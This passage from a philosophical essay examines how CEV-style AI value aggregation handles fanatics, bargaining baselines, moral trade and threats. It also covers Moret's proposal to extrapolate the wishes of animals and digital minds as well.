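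Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have reservations about the rule itself, because it treats a guaranteed ban in half the galaxies as equal to an even chance of a ban in all of them, although many people would strongly prefer one to the other. They tentatively conclude that someone unsure about morality would do better to weigh the theories directly.

### Cederborg's fanatics

Cederborg's objection starts from the lottery. He assumes that every delegate represents its person perfectly, so that nothing has gone wrong with the extrapolation. A tiny number of fanatics believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves to suffer as much as possible. They are not bluffing to get a better deal, since this is what they sincerely think is right. The worst thing the AI could do to the heretics is Maximum Punishment, and there is also a Lesser Punishment. The negotiation then goes like this:

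1. The fanatics' delegates believe that a few votes for Maximum Punishment give it a small chance of happening. They will cast those votes unless somebody offers them something better.
2. The heretics' delegates believe in the same lottery, so they take that small chance seriously.
3. The fanatics would give up a small chance of Maximum Punishment for a large chance of the Lesser Punishment.
4. If Maximum Punishment is bad enough, the heretics would also prefer a large chance of the Lesser Punishment to a small chance of the greater one.
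5. Most delegates on both sides therefore vote for the Lesser Punishment. It has the most votes, so the AI carries it out.

No lottery takes place, and the fanatics could never have won a vote on their own. The heretics agree to the punishment because they want to avoid a danger that the designers invented.

The Lesser Punishment need not be mild, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. Cederborg imagines that for each heretic the AI creates 10^15 minds, designed so that that heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments each of them for 10^15 subjective years. That is 10^30 years of torment per heretic. By comparison, the 10^24 tormented people in Vinding's vast future, living 80 years each, would suffer for a total of about 10^26 years.

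The Nash rule would not prevent this. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found that it gives a view with 1 per cent of the weight everything it wants when disagreement would be a disaster for the other 99 per cent but hardly worse than losing for the 1 per cent. If the fanatics make up 1 per cent and the choice is between the Lesser Punishment and what everyone else wants, the rule selects the Lesser Punishment whenever Maximum Punishment is more than about 10,000 times as bad for the heretics, and a superintelligence could presumably devise a punishment that bad.

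A reader of Cederborg's post observed that the flaw does not depend on such extreme numbers. It could arise among five people dividing up cake and spankings if one of them were a sadist.

### A baseline worse than nothing

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note that he added to Arbital in 2023, and he restated it in simpler numbers. Let heaven be worth 1 to an ordinary person, an empty future 0, and hell −100. Suppose 1 per cent of people really want hell for everyone but themselves. If the talks fail and a randomly chosen person becomes dictator, the others can expect

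0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

The other delegates would consider the lottery worse than getting nothing, so they would rather let the 1 per cent use every galaxy for its own harmless purposes. A hundredth of humanity could therefore "steal the entire future".

That is the most the 1 per cent could demand, and they might get less. Suppose they value owning everything as much as they value hell, and owning half of everything half as much. The weighted Nash rule would then give them about 2 per cent of the resources, twice their share of the population. The parliamentary model does not specify which bargaining rule the delegates follow, so the minority could end up with anything from a small share of the resources to all of them.

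Suffering-focused people are in a weaker bargaining position than anyone else. For someone who gives suffering ten times as much weight, hell is worth −1,000 and the baseline is worth 0.99 − 10 = −9.01. That person's delegate would accept an otherwise empty future in which up to 0.9 per cent was hell, while an ordinary delegate would refuse one with more than about 0.01 per cent.

| View | Hell, if heaven is worth 1 | Baseline with 1% fanatics | Fanatics needed to make the baseline worse than nothing |
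|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person in Yudkowsky's example | −100 | −0.01 | About 1% |
| Suffering weighted 10 times more | −1,000 | −9.01 | About 0.1% |
| Suffering weighted 1,000 times more | −100,000 | −999 | About 0.001% |
| No happiness can make up for hell | No finite number | Worse than nothing | Any at all |

When the delegates discussed the ban, the 5 benefited from caring so much about one question, because they could concede things they hardly valued. But against someone who wants torment, caring that much makes them willing to give up almost anything.

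Newberry and Ord object to the name "random dictator" for their voting method, because the delegates bargain first and may end up voting for a compromise. But Cederborg's fanatics cause harm during that bargaining, because the delegates expect that if it fails, everyone will vote for their own favourite and a dictator will be drawn at random.

Yudkowsky called this "more-than-sufficient reason not to start from random-dictator as a negotiation baseline". He added that anyone who cannot reliably see the point, "potentially including Eliezer", is not reliably smart enough to build CEV. He proposes no replacement baseline in the note. He had earlier used the parliamentary model to explain why vegans need not seize control of the AI. That argument still works if other people are merely indifferent to animals, but only with a baseline that gives the vegans something to bargain with.

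### Looking for a safer baseline

The lottery gives small groups power regardless of their aims, so dropping it and letting the most votes win would take power from the 5 who want to prevent torment as well as from the fanatics who want to cause it. The other 95 could outvote the 5 on everything and would gain nothing by negotiating with them. As Cederborg warns, even a narrow majority could again do whatever it liked to everyone else.

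A baseline in which everyone gets their own worst outcome gave the 5 a ban everywhere, but it would be catastrophic with fanatics in the parliament. In Yudkowsky's example, an ordinary person's worst outcome is certain hell, so their baseline falls from −0.01 to −100. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a refinement that ignores any option if some alternative is better for at least one side and worse for none. This stops a pointlessly awful option from shifting the baseline, such as their example of a grant proposal to inject rats with random chemicals, which nobody thinks is the best use of the money. The refinement would not remove hell, because hell is what the fanatics want most.

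Equal shares of resources would protect people who care only about their own lives, since no fanatic could touch anyone else's share. People who care about other minds would still be exposed, because fanatics could fill their own galaxies with such minds. Yudkowsky's figures compare what different people can do with the same amount of resources. If a fanatic can use a galaxy to make things 100 times as bad, in other people's eyes, as one of them could use it to make things good, then giving fanatics 1 per cent of the galaxies is as dangerous as giving them a 1 per cent chance of dictatorship. The sum again comes to −0.01, or −9.01 for the person who gives suffering ten times the weight.

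The delegates could also assume that the AI will do nothing without an agreement. Fanatics would then have no more power than they already have. But, as with vetoes, this would favour people who were happy with the way things were going, and the 95 might expect to settle the galaxies without a ban even if the AI did nothing.

An empty future, worth 0 to most people, would be the safest baseline against fanatics, because nobody would accept a deal they considered worse than that. But a strict negative utilitarian would reject any populated future that contained pain, since an empty one is already the best she can imagine. The talks would fail and everyone would get the empty future, which most people would find as unacceptable as she would find hell.

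### What both sides can gain

These problems concern what happens when talks fail and leave the case for bargaining largely intact. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes how people with different moral views can make deals that each thinks improve the world. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and thinks animals do not matter. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to the poor. She roughly doubles the good she does for animals, and his change of diet sends several hundred dollars a year to people he wants to help, though it is less convenient for him.

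People with opposing goals can still trade. For example, if Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for it, their gifts would largely cancel out, so they could agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead. Suffering-focused people could make a similar deal with people who want to spread life through space, if both sides would otherwise spend resources obstructing each other.

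In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik imagines a deal between deep ecologists and animal welfarists, who each have an even chance of controlling the first powerful AI. If they fight, each side can expect 50 points out of 100. Because the ecologists care more about large, majestic animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects, the two sides could instead remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and keep examples of everything. Tomasik values this compromise at about 60 points for each side. He has serious doubts about settling space, but would let others do it in the hope that they would take precautions against suffering.

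Tomasik admits that such bargains reflect power rather than fairness. CEV would change that by giving everyone an equal vote. This would help suffering-focused people who have little money or influence, but it might hurt a movement that could otherwise have grown. Tomasik would not settle early for too little on wild animals, because he thinks the movement to help them could become much larger.

Some people have good reason not to compromise. Tomasik gives the example of someone who thinks a brain twice as large is worth four times as much. Half the matter in the universe would give her only a quarter of the value, so she would rather toss a coin for all of it. Someone who wants no torment anywhere, and sees no value in a partial reduction, is in a similar position. She would prefer a 5 per cent chance of a complete ban to a certain 90 per cent cut in torment, so her delegate would reject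 narrower bans that someone who wants fewer victims would gladly accept.

Some people regard certain things as sacred, and offering them money makes them less willing to give those things up. Tomasik notes that they may still trade one sacred value for another. An environmentalist would be insulted by an offer of extra galaxies in return for a forest without pain, but might listen if the suffering-focused delegates offered to help save species from extinction.

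Ord thinks the main practical obstacle to moral trade is trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul really gives up meat, and that he would not have done so without the deal. An AI that can predict people's behaviour could check both. Even then, a trade can make the world worse in the eyes of people who had no part in it. It can also reward people for starting something bad so that others will pay them to stop, as with paying owners to cancel torment. Ord doubts that such rewards could make moral trade harmful overall, since people who saw their offers backfiring would stop making them. But someone who believes that torment will follow if she stops paying may continue even when her offers backfire.

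### Threats

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* presents trade as a major source of hope, but threats as one of the main reasons for doubt. In its example, Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources for something he thinks is worthless. Whether he complies or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed.

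Alice differs from Cederborg's fanatics, who would punish the heretics even if nobody could offer them anything to refrain. An AI that understood her motives could tell the difference, and its designers could make it disregard any wish for harm that a person holds only to put pressure on others. But MacAskill warns, in his summary of *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, that groups might change their own values, or bind themselves irrevocably, to make a threat believable. If Alice altered herself until she truly wanted the animals to suffer, the designers would have to decide whether to count a wish acquired in this way.

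Threats do the most damage when someone carries them out. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that if suffering counts for much more than happiness, a small share of resources spent on executed threats could destroy most of the value of the future. On Yudkowsky's figures, hell in 1 per cent of the galaxies would cancel heaven in all the others. Even if everyone always gave in, so that nobody carried out a threat, people who refuse to make threats could lose most of their resources to those who do. MacAskill writes that unless people prevent threats, the future could "even end up worse than nothing".

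Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend trying hard to prevent such threats, even if this requires some sacrifice, though they are not sure that everyone would agree to a legal system that could prevent them or that such a system would last. A single AI that enforced every agreement would be better able to prevent threats than a group of rivals, but it could prevent only those that counted as threats under its own rules.

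### Leaving out wishes to harm

The simplest fix would be to ignore anyone's wish to see others suffer. Cederborg's rule disregards hostile wishes about a person unless that person accepts them. This removes Maximum Punishment as an option, so the heretics no longer have a reason to vote for the lesser punishment. Most people would probably welcome such an exclusion because they would lose nothing they value, and a thoughtful fanatic would have to admit that others might use the lottery against him.

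Like Cederborg's rule, any such exclusion would do nothing about torment that is only a side effect. If the lottery were removed along with the fanatics, the 5 would also lose what made other delegates listen to theirs. They might then be safer from hell but less able to prevent the torment in Vinding's future.

People would also disagree about what counts as a wish to harm. A man who wants murderers to suffer says he wants justice. An environmentalist who wants real wolves to hunt real deer would refuse a painless version, though she does not want the deer to be in pain. A strict negative utilitarian might want a painless end to all life, which nearly everyone else would call the worst possible harm. If the extrapolated majority decided which wishes count as harmful, it might exclude the negative utilitarian and keep the other two. If the programmers decided, they would be making the kind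 of moral decision that Yudkowsky wanted to keep out of the AI.

They could instead leave everyone's wishes in the negotiation and change only what happens if it fails. The delegates would still expect a lottery, but its winner could choose only among futures without extreme suffering in newly created minds. If the fanatics' favourite among those futures is worth 0 to other people, the ordinary person's baseline rises from −0.01 to 0.99. In the bargain over the ban and the delay, the 5 would no longer have to make concessions to get the ban, because it would hold unless they agreed to give it up. They would also get a delay of about 50 of the 1,000 years, if a shorter delay is worth proportionally less to both sides.

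This commits the programmers to less than an outright ban does, since the delegates could agree to lift the restriction. A majority that found it too burdensome could offer the 5 something in return, such as help for wild animals. But the programmers would still be deciding which side has to offer concessions to the other. In Yudkowsky's example of al-Qaeda building a superintelligence, al-Qaeda's programmers could use the same method to ban unbelief whenever talks failed, and everyone else would have to bargain for the right not to believe.

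## Including animals and digital minds among those extrapolated

Under all the remedies so far, nonhuman victims depend on people to object for them. An AI could instead extrapolate the victims' own wishes, so that a caged hen's wishes would count against the cage whether or not any human objected. Suffering-focused people would then be an even smaller fraction of those whose wishes count, but they might still get much of what they want.

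### Moret's proposal

Moret (2023), in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, proposes Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition (SCEV). The AI would pursue what all present and future sentient beings would agree they want if they had much longer to think in better conditions. Sentient beings are those whose experiences can feel good or bad. Moret would include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, which covers farm animals, wild animals, many invertebrates and possible digital minds.

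To extrapolate a squirrel, the AI would build a detailed model of its mind and work out how its preferences would change if it knew more and reasoned better. This would change only the model, not the squirrel, just as CEV would with a person. Moret argues that if this is possible for human minds, it should be possible for simpler ones. Squirrels cannot reflect on their values, but humans cannot work out their own extrapolated volition either. He admits that nobody has any idea what a squirrel's extrapolated volition would contain.

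Extrapolating animals is also difficult because CEV extrapolates people towards who they wish they were. If a man hates his own cruelty, the AI can extrapolate him towards being less cruel. A squirrel presumably has no wish to be a different kind of squirrel, so the programmers would have to choose the direction. Yudkowsky saw a similar problem with infants, since the idea that they should grow into adults comes from their genes and parents, not their own minds. A squirrel given a philosopher's education might get most of its values from that education. Still, almost any method should show that the squirrel does not want to be in agony, which is the wish that matters most here.

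### Why human sympathy may not be enough

Moret asks readers to imagine an AI that extrapolates only men's values, or only those of the chief executive of the company that built it. On reflection, men might care about women as much as about themselves, but few people would accept the arrangement just because of that possibility. He thinks humans are even less likely to give animals' interests the weight they deserve, because people care most about those who resemble them. He also cites factory farming, arguing that if men had kept everyone else in such conditions for a small pleasure, we would trust an AI that extrapolated only men's values even less.

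Today's behaviour is weak evidence of what extrapolated people would want. But Moret's argument holds even if there is only a real chance that they would neglect animals, because so much suffering could follow. People might take wildlife to other planets because they love nature, or accidentally carry microbes there that eventually evolve into animals. The AI might run simulations of history so detailed that the simulated creatures feel pain. It might even create suffering inside its own programs to control them, much as pain evolved to guide animals.

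Non-humans are also easier to harm on a vast scale. Digital minds may take few resources to copy, and wild animals keep breeding and suffering without anyone causing it, whereas humans in the same position would try to resist or escape. It can also be hard to tell whether an unfamiliar mind is suffering.

### Yudkowsky's reasons for extrapolating only living humans

Arbital defends leaving even mammals out of the extrapolation. The programmers could be wrong to give them a say, and including them from the start might make the mistake permanent. If nearly everyone would decide on reflection that animals should have a say, people's extrapolated volitions can add them. Adding animals later is probably easier than removing them, since animals with votes could oppose their removal.

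However, this corrects the omission only if enough humans come to see it as a mistake. Arbital says that including animals would not have been right if people's extrapolated volitions decided against it. But under Arbital's own moral theory, someone whose extrapolated volition still favours including animals has no reason to accept the majority's answer as right.

Arbital also warns that extrapolated animals might outvote humans and choose to become God-Emperors who rule over other, suffering animals. Moret discusses a similar worry about predators and replies that their victims would have votes too. The victims' wish to escape intense suffering would be about as strong as a wish can be, whereas under CEV only sympathetic humans would oppose that suffering. This is persuasive if the victims are numerous, but Moret has no idea what an extrapolated squirrel would want, so he cannot be sure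 how extrapolated predators would vote.

Arbital concedes that these two arguments, taken alone, would also let the people who build the AI extrapolate only themselves. It therefore relies most on fairness. Programmers have no reason to favour someone who wants animals protected over someone who does not, so it is fair to ask the first person to use some of her influence to protect them. Animals do not fund the project or decide whether to allow it, and they will not fight over being left out. "Everyone alive" is also a simple group to agree on without long negotiations.

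Moret answers that fairness towards humans cannot settle the matter, because everyone the AI affects has a claim to a say. He also considers Yampolskiy's objection that CEV would in effect replace humanity with an enhanced version of itself, an objection that would apply to animals too. Moret replies that only the models of these beings need to change, and that wiser models are unlikely to want to kill and replace the beings they represent.

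### Who has to cooperate and who matters

In a forum discussion of *Moral Alignment*, a post about Ronen Bar's idea that AI should be good for all sentient beings, commenters made Arbital's argument more bluntly. One said that inclusion in the extrapolation base has nothing to do with moral status. In this commenter's view, humans are included because they have to cooperate to get the AI built, and anyone who cares about animals brings that concern into the extrapolation. Another warned that if vegans insisted on including animals, ancestor worshippers on including the dead, and others on including trees, nobody would agree on anything and the powerful would take over.

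This is a good reason to prefer a simple rule, but not a reason for that rule to be one equal vote for each living human. Infants and isolated tribes cannot obstruct the project either. Arbital includes them partly because ignoring powerless living people seems unkind and because they will be present in the future, and both reasons apply equally to a living pig. A reader on Arbital made the opposite objection, that equal votes would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, whose cooperation matters most. Tomasik, too, has called the choice of whom to include arbitrary.

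Asking people who care about animals to use their own influence to protect them is fair between humans with equal votes, but it seems less fair to the animals. A hen has no vote, so her safety depends on strangers who also want other things, and she suffers if they run out of influence or prefer to help pandas. Similarly, if an AI extrapolated only men, a woman would hardly be reassured to hear that it treated all men equally, including those who had to give something up to protect her.

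In practice, a few committed humans may be enough to protect a potential victim when nobody else gains much from hurting her. The cooperation argument is weakest for digital minds. People might include a powerful AI in the extrapolation base because they need its help, but a helpless simulated mind, which is most at risk of torture, would have nothing to offer them.

### Outvoted by ants

If animals have votes, the AI needs a rule for how much each vote counts. *Moral Value for Sentient Animals*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, describes a failed attempt to design a moral system that includes animals. The table compares the total weight of the world's ants, of which there are about 20 quadrillion, with that of eight billion humans.

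| How the AI weighs each individual | Human | Ant | Which species has more weight in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1 | 1 | Ants, by 2.5 million to 1 |
| By the logarithm of its number of synapses | 14 | 8 | Ants, by 1.4 million to 1 |
| Roughly by the resources it needs | 1 | 0.0000001 | Humans, by 4 to 1 |

The resources that support one human could support millions of ants. An AI that maximised total wellbeing under either of the first two rules might therefore shrink humanity to a breeding population of about a hundred. The post concludes that only something like the third rule avoids this, and admits that the rule is ad hoc and chosen for its result.

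In an online exchange about his paper, Moret suggested multiplying the strength of a being's interests by the probability that it is sentient. For ants to have only as much total weight as humans, the AI would have to discount each ant's interests by a factor of 2.5 million, which is hard to justify by doubts about sentience alone. He also pointed out that extrapolated ants might not want what ants want now, but then humanity's survival would depend on wishes that nobody can predict. It also isn't clear that suffering-focused people should welcome an ant majority, since the ants might want an end to disease and predators, or they might mainly want to increase their numbers.

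A critic of the paper imagined a vast alien civilisation whose members each slightly dislike that humans exist. If there were enough of them, an AI that adds up everyone's wishes would kill us. Another commenter replied that any procedure for combining a group's wishes risks this kind of mob rule, including ordinary CEV. But the danger grows as the group becomes larger and more varied.

### What the victims would vote for

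An animal can want to avoid pain without holding a suffering-focused view. A hen might accept some pain for a longer life or for chicks, and her wish to escape agony does not imply any view on whether happiness elsewhere could make up for it. Many animals would presumably want to keep living, so including them would add opposition to the painless end of all life that some strict negative utilitarians might prefer.

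Whether victims can protect themselves depends on how many others gain from their suffering. Suppose the AI caps everyone's scale at 1, each victim loses the full 1, and no sympathisers vote. In the first two rows, 95 people benefit from a farm with 1,000 hens. In the last row, happy people in Vinding's vast future benefit from what they save by doing without safeguards.

| Case | Beings who gain | Victims | Victims win if each gain is below |
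|---|---|---|---|
| Farm, each hen counts as much as a person | 95 | 1,000 | 1, so they always win |
| Farm, each hen counts a thousandth as much | 95 | 1,000 | About 0.01 |
| Vast future, everyone counts equally | About 10^32 | 10^24 | 0.00000001 |

Moret thinks that under SCEV, vast suffering caused or allowed by the AI "would almost become impossible". That is plausible for a planet of miserable wildlife, where the victims may be most of the population, but not for the vast future, where they are a tiny minority. If safeguards made the outcome 0.01 worse for everyone else, the victims would be outweighed a million to one. Even if torment counted as a thousand times worse than the cap allows, they would be outweighed a thousand to one.

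On the same capped scale, a suffering-focused 5 per cent of the population could insist on safeguards that require so little sacrifice. For rare torment, then, the number of bystanders who object matters much more than whether the victims have a vote, so including the victims would not make the minority's values unnecessary.

Including animals does far more for those that are already suffering. In the earlier scoring model, five people who wanted the AI to help wild animals scored only 50 of the 300 needed. Suppose 1,000 wild animals also want food and relief with strength 10, but with a clarity of only 0.1, because the AI can barely predict where their reflection would lead. They add 1,000 to the support. If the other 95 people object with strength 3, the score is 480 and the AI helps.

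The animals would not agree on everything, however, since foxes want to eat rabbits that do not want to be eaten. *Moral Value for Sentient Animals* points out that the AI might need to invent wriggling artificial food for snakes and grow nerveless living tissue for internal parasites. The AI would also have to limit births, and animals that want offspring might vote against such limits, even if many of the offspring would otherwise starve.

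### Minds that do not exist yet

Most of the suffering in a large future would happen to beings who do not exist today and so have no wishes to extrapolate. Moret therefore proposes that the AI should always serve the beings who exist at the time and add new ones as soon as they come to exist. He rejects the simpler rule of satisfying whoever will exist after the AI has acted, because the AI could then create enormous numbers of digital minds with trivial wishes, satisfy them all and ignore everybody else.

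Moret's version leaves the decision to create a mind with those who already exist. A mind created for torture gets a vote only once it exists, when the torture may already have begun. If it runs a million times faster than a human brain, it will experience more than 11 days in the first second. An AI that foresaw the mind's objection could refuse to create the mind, but that would mean counting the wishes of a being that does not exist, which Moret's rule does not require.

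Moret expects those who already have votes to be careful about creating new minds, because they will know that each new mind also gets a vote. But they could also design minds that approve of however their makers treat them. And if SCEV, like CEV, lets extrapolated beings rewrite the procedure, they could vote to exclude digital minds before any exist.

### Trying to include everyone and failing

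Moret does not conclude that anyone should build SCEV. An AI that valued digital minds might create huge numbers of them and then fail to recognise their suffering, which is less likely with an AI that cared about them less. If a programming error reversed the AI's goal, it would pursue the opposite of what all sentient beings want. A campaign for SCEV could also provoke a backlash from people who prefer CEV and leave animals worse off. In the online exchange, Moret said that his critics' objections had made him less confident that implementing SCEV would be best overall.

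A narrower version would count only an animal's or digital mind's wish to escape its own extreme suffering. That would remove the risk of animal God-Emperors and of ants voting for more ants, while keeping the wish that the AI can predict best. The AI would still need to decide how much each being counts, and victims of rare torment would still be outnumbered. The programmers would also be giving one kind of wish special status before anyone had voted, which is close to building in the ban on torture that Yudkowsky refused to include.
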